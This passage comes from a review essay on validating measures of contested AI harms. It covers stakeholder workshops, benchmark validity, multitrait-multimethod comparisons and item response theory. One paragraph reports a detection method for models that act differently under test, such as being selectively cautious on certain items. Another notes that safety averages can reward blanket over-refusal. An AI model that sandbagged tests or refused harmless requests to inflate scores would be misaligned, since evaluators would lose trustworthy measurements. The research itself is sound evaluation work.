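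Participants also described failures to credit a group for what it created. One mentioned companies that repackaged the Chinese game of mahjong for white buyers and sold it as their own creation. The definition covers this only in part, since a seller can hide a game's origins without making any groups seem alike. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding a pattern for unrecognized cultural contributions. Depending on its wording, this pattern might also cover reports that leave out a woman scientist's part in a discovery.

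A few participants considered labels such as "conspiracy theorist", "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" (a supporter of Donald Trump) to be erasure, because they let listeners dismiss someone without hearing them. Nguyen and colleagues answer that these labels refer to ideological positions, not to marginalized social groups. They don't recommend adding a pattern for such labels, but leave open whether the concept of erasure should cover them.

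### Which activities to keep

Nguyen and colleagues recommend at least three of the activities: personal experiences, labelling and the handout. The experiences produced the richest material, including the idea that erasure works by controlling a narrative. The labelling task exposed disputed boundaries. The handout gave participants a shared vocabulary, and some asked to reconsider their labels. It also led them to think of new cases, such as answering one group's complaint by pointing to another group's suffering.

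The sentences participants made up were less useful. Many were ambiguous without context, and some were single phrases, such as "ladies and gentlemen", which were hard to compare with the twelve patterns. The scenarios worked better for questions about how AI systems should behave. In one, a user makes an antisemitic claim and the system replies that there are many perspectives to consider. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should be neutral in such cases or follow the ethics of a professional.

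The study has important limits. All the workshops took place in one city, and most participants were under 35. The activities were built around an existing definition, which may have kept people from proposing a different one. Four of the six researchers had co-written the definition they were testing. One of them, Hannah Washington, checked the team's reading of speech act theory but, to avoid bias, did not code the transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues did not build an instrument from the revised definition, so it is unclear how much the changes would affect a measured rate of erasure, or whether they would make it more valid.

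### From comments to an automated measure

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure whether images misrepresent a culture. The researchers worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK and 17 people from the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Kerala. Participants looked at pictures of objects important to their communities, such as guide canes and Kerala's racing boats, and explained which pictures they would show to the public. The researchers turned these comments into a rubric for each object, with roughly five to ten yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet all of them to count as appropriate.

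The participants knew things that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, missed when the researchers prompted it to write its own rubrics. Its rubrics required a braille notetaker to have a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

But the participants also disagreed with each other on 33% of the images. The researchers therefore left out the most contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. As a result, the rubrics cover only what participants largely agreed on, and the score doesn't reflect the view that the tape makes a cane look wrong. The rubrics matched the majority's judgement on more than 80% of the workshop images, but those judgements had also helped to shape the rubrics.

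Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new images. It agreed with a researcher's labels 78% to 88% of the time, depending on the object. But most of the images failed, so for five of the six objects, a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the racing boat images, all of which the researcher rejected. A newer model might do better, but someone would still have to check that it applied the rubrics as the community intended.

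### Why developers pass over published measures

Developers are stakeholders too, and a measure that affected groups endorse will achieve little if no developer uses it. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2024 interviews with 12 people whose jobs included evaluating language-model systems for representational harms. No published instrument had more than two users among them, and five of the interviewees had been unable to use any.

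Harvey and colleagues asked about seven qualities of an instrument:

- validity
- reliability
- specificity to the system and its use
- extensibility (how easily others can adapt it)
- scalability
- interpretability
- actionability (whether anyone can act on the result)

All the interviewees put validity and specificity first. One examined a dataset that was supposed to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for workplace situations, which ordinary chat conversations didn't cover. Half were uncomfortable using any public test set, because the answers might have been in a model's training data.

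Interviewees usually considered interpretability and actionability only after an instrument had passed those first checks. One asked how high or low a score must be to indicate a problem, which can't be determined from the number alone. Some gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it. This could lead a company to neglect a harm that matters to the people affected because its engineers don't know how to fix it. No interviewee had rejected an instrument for being unreliable, perhaps because so many had already failed on other grounds.

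People can have practical reasons not to use an instrument, even a useful one. Interviewees mentioned data licences, rules against sending customers' data to outside tools, and a lack of time to search for existing tests. One company wanted about 30 test cases that should never fail after a software change, but it was unclear how to extract them from a large benchmark. Several interviewees also had little incentive to measure representational harms.

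Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish their definitions, report typical scores on known datasets, and build instruments from separate parts that others can replace. A company could then keep a definition that stakeholders had checked and add prompts from its own product, although it would need to test whether the adapted version is valid.

These interviews can't show how common the problems are. The researchers sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and interviewed one of them. They found the other 11 through their networks, social media and referrals. People who had struggled with published instruments may have been more willing to talk. Still, several of the 12 had responded to the problems by building private instruments, whose definitions people outside the company may never see.

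### The case for sharing authority

Nguyen and colleagues asked participants for their views but kept the final decision about the definition. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, argue that the people concerned should have more power than that when a concept is thick, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Their main example is well-being, but erasure and fairness are also thick concepts.

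Alexandrova and Fabian see three options for researchers who measure a thick concept. Researchers can redefine it as a technical term without claiming to capture the everyday idea, make the value judgement themselves, or settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the people affected. The first option is acceptable for theoretical work far from any application. Researchers can also rely on their own judgement when a result holds under every reasonable definition. But when a measure may guide policy, whoever defines it gains power over other people's lives. Alexandrova and Fabian argue that scientists should share that power because they have no special authority to decide what a good life is.

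A measure can sound democratic without giving people a say in the definition behind it. Some researchers defend questions about life satisfaction by arguing that people can answer according to whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked those people whether life satisfaction represents their idea of well-being, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 captures it.

One proposal is to combine three kinds of expertise. People who live with a problem know most about what the concept should include. Researchers know how to turn that concept into a scale, and service providers know whether a questionnaire will work in practice. Each group can comment on everything, and none should dominate.

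Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to measure whether its clients were thriving. They began with a survey that received 1,550 responses. According to *The Value of Researcher Reflexivity in the Coproduction of Public Policy*, three academics, four people with experience of financial hardship and five charity staff then formed a working group and interviewed each other over several months. Another 12 people who had experienced hardship reviewed the resulting theory and mostly suggested changes to its wording, and clients were asked to endorse it in a second survey. The researchers used grant money to pay their project partners for their time.

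The project shows that sharing authority over a definition is feasible on a small scale. It doesn't yet show that doing so produces a good measure, because the group had no fully validated scale when Alexandrova and Fabian published their paper. By then, the charity had decided that its different activities needed different measures.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, make a broader complaint about who controls AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who listed powerlessness among the forms of oppression, which they take to mean taking part in something without authority over its terms. Users rely on scores they can't check or challenge. Many researchers are in a similar position, because their careers depend on doing well on tests that a few wealthy institutions made popular.

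Asking more people for their opinions doesn't necessarily give them any authority. Branford and Kraft cite Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They endorse earlier criticism that such platforms are falsely marketed as democratic, because voters have no space to debate what makes an answer good and companies use the votes to improve their own products. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where different stakeholders can discuss and contest evaluations, with separate evaluations for each context.

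Branford and Kraft's evidence supports their complaint about company control of tests better than it supports their remedy, democratic oversight. For example, OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and didn't disclose its role until it announced a model that did well on it. This is a good reason to want independent control of tests. But Branford and Kraft don't compare measures made under democratic oversight with measures made by companies, so it is still unclear whether democratic oversight would produce more valid measures.

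### Cost, representation, capture and expertise

Cost is the most practical objection to involving stakeholders. The main workshops on erasure cost only $1,725 in payments to participants, but planning them and analysing the transcripts took far more work. Nguyen and colleagues argue that people need to debate a definition in depth only once, and that software can then apply it to any number of outputs. However, boundaries drawn in New York may not make sense in Lagos. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their approach may not suit national or international statistics.

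It is also unclear whom the participants speak for. Johnson and colleagues treat their participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who is blind or comes from Kerala. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) describes a further dispute about whose values should count. Alexandrova and Fabian give special weight to the people who use a measure or are subject to it. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder prefers the values of the wider democratic public, because measures tailored to particular groups may undermine trust in science. For erasure, the wider public could include many people who see no harm in sentences that a minority finds erasing.

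Organizers can also use participation for their own ends. A developer could invite sympathetic people, show them a finished definition, and advertise their approval. An advocacy group could do the same. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that participation can become box-ticking or public relations, and say there is no simple fix. Aguilera Briones proposes auditing who wrote a definition. Auditors could also examine consultations and report who chose the participants, who paid them, and which of their objections the organizers rejected.

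Ohnesorge's own objection is that stakeholders' values may conflict with what good measurement requires. Seismologists once ranked earthquakes by their local effects, including panic and damage to buildings. These scales helped people in danger zones, who contributed reports. But the steps between levels weren't equal, and different effects could indicate different levels for the same earthquake. Seismologists eventually got a precise scale by redefining an earthquake's size as a physical property of its source, though the new numbers were of little use for mapping local risks.

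Ohnesorge concludes that researchers may often have to choose between a truly quantitative scale, with equal steps, and following stakeholders' values. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that involving the public may mean technical compromises, but they point out that statistical checks have drawbacks too. Health researchers sometimes drop a question that patients consider crucial because the answers lack the right statistical properties. In a later paper on economic inequality, summarized in LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026), Alessandra Basso and Alexandrova argue that such conflicts call for case-by-case compromises.

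The earthquake example is a stronger objection to some harm metrics than to others. A count of replies that match a published list doesn't need equal steps of severity, because 40 matching replies are twice as many as 20. An average severity score does, because it depends on a move from 1 to 2 being as bad as a move from 3 to 4. Stakeholders who ask for severity scores may be asking for something that nobody knows how to justify. One measure probably needn't replace the other, since seismologists later revived the scales of local effects, which they needed to reduce the risks from earthquakes.

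### Consulting people or letting them decide

Consultation and shared authority differ most when the organizers disagree with the participants. In the New York workshops, participants raised both uncredited cultural contributions and dismissive labels, and the researchers chose which to recommend adding. The Turn2us group had to reach a consensus that included people who had experienced hardship. Organizers can overrule advisers who have no veto, as Amsterdam did when its Participation Council opposed the city's plan to use an algorithm to screen welfare applications.

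Consultation can work well even with a small, unrepresentative group. One participant can point out that a definition overlooks mahjong, and researchers can check this regardless of the participant's politics. A binding decision requires a more representative group. If 23 mostly liberal New Yorkers had the final say, their view that opposing special treatment is erasure would become part of a metric that might be applied to conservatives, who had almost no say in it.

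A developer that wants to share authority would need to choose participants more fairly than through advertisements and word of mouth, and to say in advance which questions they will decide. Participants could settle conceptual disputes, such as whether a women-only event counts as erasure, while engineers remain responsible for making the software follow the definition. If participants are still divided after discussion, the developer could publish the rate both with and without the disputed pattern.

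## Testing whether a harm benchmark measures what it names

A benchmark for a harm consists of a fixed set of prompts and a scorer. Even if everyone accepts the benchmark's definition of the harm, it may measure something else. A test of privacy violations, for example, might mostly measure how often a chatbot refuses suspicious-sounding requests. When the definition is disputed, researchers have no agreed set of correct labels that would reveal this mistake, because people who reject the definition also reject the labels based on it.

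Evaluators therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the kinds in the table, which come from psychological testing.

| Evidence | Question | What it can show without an agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Obvious mismatches between the name and the prompts |
| Content | Does the test cover every important part of the definition? | Which parts of a written definition are missing |
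| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same harm? | Whether different methods lead to the same conclusion |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from measures of other things? | Whether the test really measures something else, such as general ability |
| Predictive | Do scores forecast later events? | Whether the score is useful for a particular forecast |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Side effects that count for or against using the test |

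The New York workshops on erasure gathered face, content and consequential evidence by asking people what they thought. Convergent and discriminant evidence comes from comparing scores. If two privacy benchmarks rank 20 chatbots in nearly the same order, that is convergent evidence for both. But if an arithmetic test also ranks them in that order, both benchmarks may be measuring general ability.

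Predictive evidence depends less on how a harm is defined. A company that wants to forecast privacy complaints can use whichever score forecasts them best, even if its staff disagree about what privacy is. This evidence requires data from real use, which few benchmarks have.

### Validity belongs to a claim

The same score can support one claim and fail to support another. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and other abilities that the problems hardly test.

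Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. If a claim is about the criterion that the test measures, evaluators mainly need to show that the test covers the right content and that the result holds in other settings. If it is about a different criterion, they need evidence that the score predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct requires convergent and discriminant evidence, and some account of how the construct relates to other things.

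In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot replies, checking the labels is enough to test the narrow claim that 4.8% of the replies match a published list of demeaning patterns. Testing the claim that 4.8% of the chatbot's replies to the public are demeaning also requires a realistic sample of prompts, which that test didn't have. If the developer claims that the chatbot respects people more than a rival does, that claim is about a construct, and other measures of respect should favour the same chatbot.

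Most psychologists and educational testers accept this view of validity. It is especially useful for contested harms, because even if the evidence doesn't justify a benchmark's name, the benchmark may still support a more modest claim.

### Comparing harms and methods together

Convergent evidence can mislead when two tests use the same method. If one judge model scores both a privacy test and a fraud test, and it marks down long answers, wordy chatbots will do badly on both. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations.

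The table below is an invented example with two harms and two benchmarks, A and B. Each number is a correlation between two rankings of the same chatbots. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The bracketed numbers on the diagonal are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated.

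| | Fraud, A | Privacy, A | Fraud, B | Privacy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, A | (0.90) | | | |
| Privacy, A | 0.40 | (0.90) | | |
| Fraud, B | 0.80 | 0.25 | (0.90) | |
| Privacy, B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

The fraud rankings from benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.80, and the privacy rankings at 0.75. Fraud and privacy rankings correlate at only 0.40 within A and 0.35 within B. The ranking therefore depends more on the harm than on the benchmark, as it should if the benchmarks measure the harms they name. If the two privacy rankings instead correlated at 0.40, and fraud and privacy within A at 0.75, a chatbot's privacy rank would depend mainly on the choice of benchmark.

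### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) applied this reasoning to five popular safety benchmarks. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to measure the same things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer, for a total of 25 combinations.

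The study tested 13 open-source models. Four were widely used chat models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three were "abliterated" variants, whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse, and six were popular models that people had trained further, some for fields like finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring.

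The scorers set very different standards. The table shows how often each one labelled answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts unsafe.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking a policy | about 29% |
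| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which uses the old and small judge model ChatGLM2-6B, gave rates close to 100% on the other prompt sets too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it when they ranked the models because it barely distinguished between them.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the standard deviation of the unsafe rates when they changed only the scorer, and again when they changed only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for changes of scorer and 9.9 for changes of prompts. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. The researchers call this result suggestive because the sample is small and the difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05 on a one-sided test).

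Results from the JailbreakBench scorer, which strictly requires harmful details, varied least between prompt sets (0.056), while results on HarmEval's prompts varied most between scorers (0.197). HarmEval used an older toxicity classifier to select prompts that sounded highly toxic, and the replies were often borderline. Scorers labelled replies more consistently when the prompts asked for specific, checkable information.

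The choice of benchmark made little difference to the ranks of the safest and least safe models. Gemma-2-9B-IT always ranked among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. One finance model in the middle moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination. A buyer comparing similar models would probably be choosing from this middle group.

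### What the privacy figures mean

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then looked at ten categories of harm. For each one, they calculated how well different benchmarks agreed when ranking the models on that category, and compared this with how well the category's rankings agreed with those for other categories in the same benchmark. Under Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, the agreement between benchmarks must be higher.

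| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
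| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the top four categories pass. Privacy has the lowest agreement between benchmarks, at 0.290. These figures are Spearman correlations (ρ), which depend on the gaps between a model's places in two rankings. For 13 models without ties, the average squared gap is 28 × (1 − ρ), so privacy's correlation corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 places (the square root of 19.9). Two random orderings would typically differ by 5.3 places, so a model's privacy rank on one benchmark is a weak predictor of its privacy rank on another.

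Within one benchmark, the correlation of 0.685 between privacy and other harms corresponds to a typical gap of only three places in the ranking. A model's privacy rank on a benchmark is easier to predict from its fraud or malware rank on the same benchmark than from its privacy rank on a different one.

Random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the privacy scores were mostly noise, they would correlate weakly with everything, including other categories in the same benchmark. Each benchmark probably measures something fairly consistent under the name of privacy, but not the same thing as the others.

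The prompts that divided the scorers most suggest how they differ. Some asked how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. One scorer might penalize any substantial explanation, while another penalizes only step-by-step instructions. Other prompts asked how a person might react to having their travel history collected without consent, and scorers differed over whether reflecting on this was unsafe. These disagreements are partly conceptual, over whether explaining a privacy violation is itself a violation, so more accurate judges would not resolve them.

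Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, so prompts under the same heading may cover different conduct. They therefore describe this analysis as exploratory rather than as a test of validity. Their experiment also can't show which part of a scorer matters most, because each scorer combines a judge model, instructions, examples, a scale and a threshold.

The favourable results need just as much caution. Three of the four passing categories pass by less than 0.01. A single correlation of 0.84 among 13 models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95, and averaging over pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only partly, because every pair uses the same models. The paper's conclusion that construct validity "holds" for concrete harms therefore seems too strong. The fraud rankings agree across benchmarks, but fraud results also correlate at 0.813 with results for other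 harms. Much of the agreement may come from a general tendency to comply with any request, which abliterated models have and cautious ones lack.

Agreement between these benchmarks is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT all use GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so their results could agree because the judge makes the same mistakes in each.

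### Benchmarks that share a name or a format

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared the model rankings from the rest.

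Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with each other, but many of the correlations among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks labelled as measuring bias can therefore rank the same models differently.

A benchmark's format sometimes mattered more than the concept it tested. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how similar the rankings would be across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers scored by a language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model scored the answers, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

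Tests of bias showed the same pattern. If two tests both measure gender bias, they should produce similar rankings. But the gender and race sections of one benchmark agreed with each other more closely than the gender sections of different benchmarks did.

BBQ, a well-known bias test, may largely measure reasoning. It consists of multiple-choice questions about social situations. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that associates strength with men might choose John, but so might a model that reads carelessly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

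BBQ also produces a bias score, but companies more often report its accuracy score, and recent announcements of commercial models frequently include no other bias result. A developer could raise the accuracy score by making its model better at reading, without making it less prejudiced on questions that require judgement even from a careful reader.

In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender and education. The test penalizes differences between groups. A model with more information about real inequality may predict larger differences and get a worse score. Researchers can't use correlations to decide whether this counts as bias, because that depends on whether a fair prediction should reflect existing inequality or ignore it.

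These comparisons have two main weaknesses. First, more capable models tend to score higher on many tests, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, so BBQ scores may be linked more to general ability than to reasoning. Second, benchmarks may disagree because their designers defined a harm in different but reasonable ways. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls validation across safety benchmarks ill-posed, because the benchmarks target many kinds of harm rather than one underlying skill.

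That objection is sound when someone expects a privacy test to agree with a bias test, but it is less convincing when two tests are both described as measuring gender bias. Even if their designers have good reasons to disagree, people who read only the scores need to know that the tests are not interchangeable.

### Item response theory

Rankings based on total scores treat every prompt alike, although some prompts reveal much more than others. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the qualities of each question along with those of each test-taker. In a safety test, the prompts are the questions and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The two-parameter version gives the probability that model m passes item j as

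P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability, its tendency to give the replies that the test rewards. The item's difficulty, bⱼ, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, aⱼ, determines how sharply the probability of passing changes around that point.

Suppose one model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty and another's is one unit below it. If the item's discrimination is 2, the models pass with probabilities of 88% and 12%, so a single reply is strong evidence of which model is more able. If the discrimination is 0.5, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, and a single reply is much weaker evidence. Researchers know none of these values in advance, so they estimate them all together from a table of which models passed which items.

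*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, applied the method to replies from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The study estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying qualities (factors) that could explain the correlations between those abilities. The factor analysis included only the 134 models with complete scores.

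One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three and named them after the benchmarks in each group.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison model and a classifier |
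| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searches for set phrases |

The first group of benchmarks contains a trade-off. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusals of harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.77 and −0.67. Three of the four benchmarks in this group reward refusing, so a model can raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind. A company that publishes a single safety average has therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, how many unhelpful refusals to accept for each harmful reply avoided.

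The other groups are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it falls in the same group as TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. AdvBench also tests refusal, but it is grouped with a benchmark about health.

The scoring method may explain the three groups. The study used each benchmark's own scorer, and the last column of the table shows that the groups coincide with three broad types of scorer. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect of format, so some of what looks like truthfulness or contextual harm may come from the method of scoring. Rescoring the AdvBench replies with a language model would help to test this. If AdvBench then grouped with the other refusal tests, the third factor would be due in large part to phrase searching.

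Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarize statistical patterns and don't necessarily refer to validated constructs. They also can't clearly tell whether there are two factors or three. Their evidence against a single "safety" ability is stronger, because the one-factor model fits badly.

The method has practical uses even if the names are wrong. The researchers estimated scores on three benchmarks from about ten items, choosing each item according to a model's previous replies. The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. This can cut the cost of running a benchmark by 97% to 99%. But a short test that accurately reproduces a long one also reproduces its faults, including any failure to measure the right thing.

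Item response theory can also help detect models that behave differently under test. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious, either throughout a test or only on certain items. Checking for improbable patterns caught at least 90% of the models that were cautious on certain items but 35% of those that were cautious throughout, and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. When the researchers also compared each model's ability with an earlier estimate, they caught 94% to 97% of all cases. They did not test models that developers had trained to evade detection.

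### How often benchmark designers check

Khan and Hadfield-Menell recount that in 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four widely used fairness benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* and catalogued pitfalls that arise when designers don't make clear what a benchmark measures.

Later reviews show that such problems are common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of validity, and this count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates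 of uncertainty to compare results.

The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, and only 8.1% of them concern alignment (whether models behave as people want). The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.524 after correction for chance).

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks the designers already knew about, usually with fixed prompts. This weakens their content evidence, because a chatbot can pass a test of familiar insults while demeaning people in ways nobody thought to include. About a third of the benchmarks (72) stated which risks they did and did not cover.

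Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which give a mild insult and a call for violence the same weight. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The other 22 relied on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

### Does the harm have to be a real property?

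Some psychologists think this focus on correlations and claims is misplaced. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. In this view, correlation is not enough. Children's heights correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, but that doesn't make measuring height a valid test of vocabulary.

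Measures of contested harms face a serious objection. If there is no fact about how much a chatbot erases people, erasure can't be what causes its erasure score. Finding the expected correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table wouldn't change that.

A written definition answers part of the objection. Containing a pattern from a published list is a real property of a reply, at least if readers can apply the list consistently. Evaluators can also test whether the pattern causes a change in the score by adding it to a reply and leaving everything else alone. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested mostly failed this kind of check.

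Borsboom's condition is useful for resolving operational disputes, but it can't settle conceptual ones. Two groups may define erasure as different, real features of a text, and each may build an instrument that responds to the feature it chose. Both instruments would be valid for their own attributes, but the groups would still disagree about which attribute should be called erasure.

The philosopher Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, replies that the causal condition is incomplete even for ordinary tests. If the attribute must cause all the variation in scores, no intelligence test is valid, because motivation and mood also affect scores. But if the attribute need only cause some of the variation, far too many tests are valid. For example, a count of complaints would be a valid measure of demeaning replies because such replies cause some complaints, even if most of the complaints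 were about slow service.

Larroulet Philippi concludes that the right standard depends on the purpose of the measurement. A scorer that misses half of the demeaning replies from every chatbot could still identify the chatbot with the lowest rate, which may be all a buyer needs. But a regulator who has set a legal limit of 2% would have to correct for the missed replies before using the same scorer.

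He also distinguishes validity, whether an instrument measures a given attribute, from validation, the work of justifying the belief that it does. Evaluators can therefore accept Borsboom's view that a test either measures an attribute or doesn't, and still recognize that they can only collect imperfect evidence about whether it does.

A composite measure may not need a single underlying cause. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate with one another. A safety score could combine privacy violations and demeaning replies in the same way. Low correlations between its parts would then not count against the score, but the designer would have to justify each part and its weight.

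### Correlations without a theory

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the logic of construct validation but criticize how researchers practise it. By that logic, a measure should fit everything known about a concept, including the best philosophical accounts of it. They argue that researchers who measure well-being rely on statistical tests and largely ignore those accounts.

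Their main argument is that very different measures can pass the same tests. For example, two measures of well-being might both correlate with money, relationships and health, but one most strongly with money and the other most strongly with relationships. Researchers could find both patterns plausible and declare both measures valid, even though at most one pattern is correct.

Real measures differ in a similar way. Questions about how satisfied people are with their lives track material prosperity more closely, while questions about feelings more closely track things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers have preferred the satisfaction questions because they correlate more strongly with income and good government. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why a better measure should have stronger correlations with these. If well-being consists of pleasant feelings,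 the weaker correlations might be correct.

Statistics can also shape the contents of a test. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, was made by using factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or anxiety, which seem far more important to whether someone is happy.

A harm benchmark could miss a harm that every model shares. Before their analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that all models passed or all models failed, since such items can't distinguish one model from another. This is reasonable for comparing models, but if every chatbot demeaned the same small minority, the filter would remove the prompts that revealed it. Rank correlations can also miss shared harms, because they don't change when every model gets worse by the same amount.

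A defender of construct validation could reply that Cronbach and Meehl always required a theory, so this criticism is an argument for using their method properly. Alexandrova and Haybron largely agree. They propose also requiring normative validity, meaning that a measure must reflect what is important about the thing it measures. They would accept a convention that researchers discuss this at least briefly, and they suggest counting it against a measure if no theory of well-being makes its subject important.

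The requirement could change which items designers keep in a harm metric. If a prompt concerns a severe harm, a designer might keep it even though every model fails it, and report the result separately from the ranking. But people who disagree about how to define a harm also disagree about what is important about it. Someone who thinks privacy is about control over personal information would want prompts about consent, while someone who thinks it is about protection from stalkers would want prompts about addresses and daily routines. Scoring the two kinds of prompt separately would let each of them see the result they care about.

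## Disagreement between raters: error or difference in values

People usually help score a harm even when a language model assigns the labels, because they write its rubric or check its work. When two raters read the same reply and only one calls it demeaning, a developer can treat the disagreement as an error to correct or as information the metric should keep. This choice can change the published number, and the developer can't tell from the labels alone which treatment is right.

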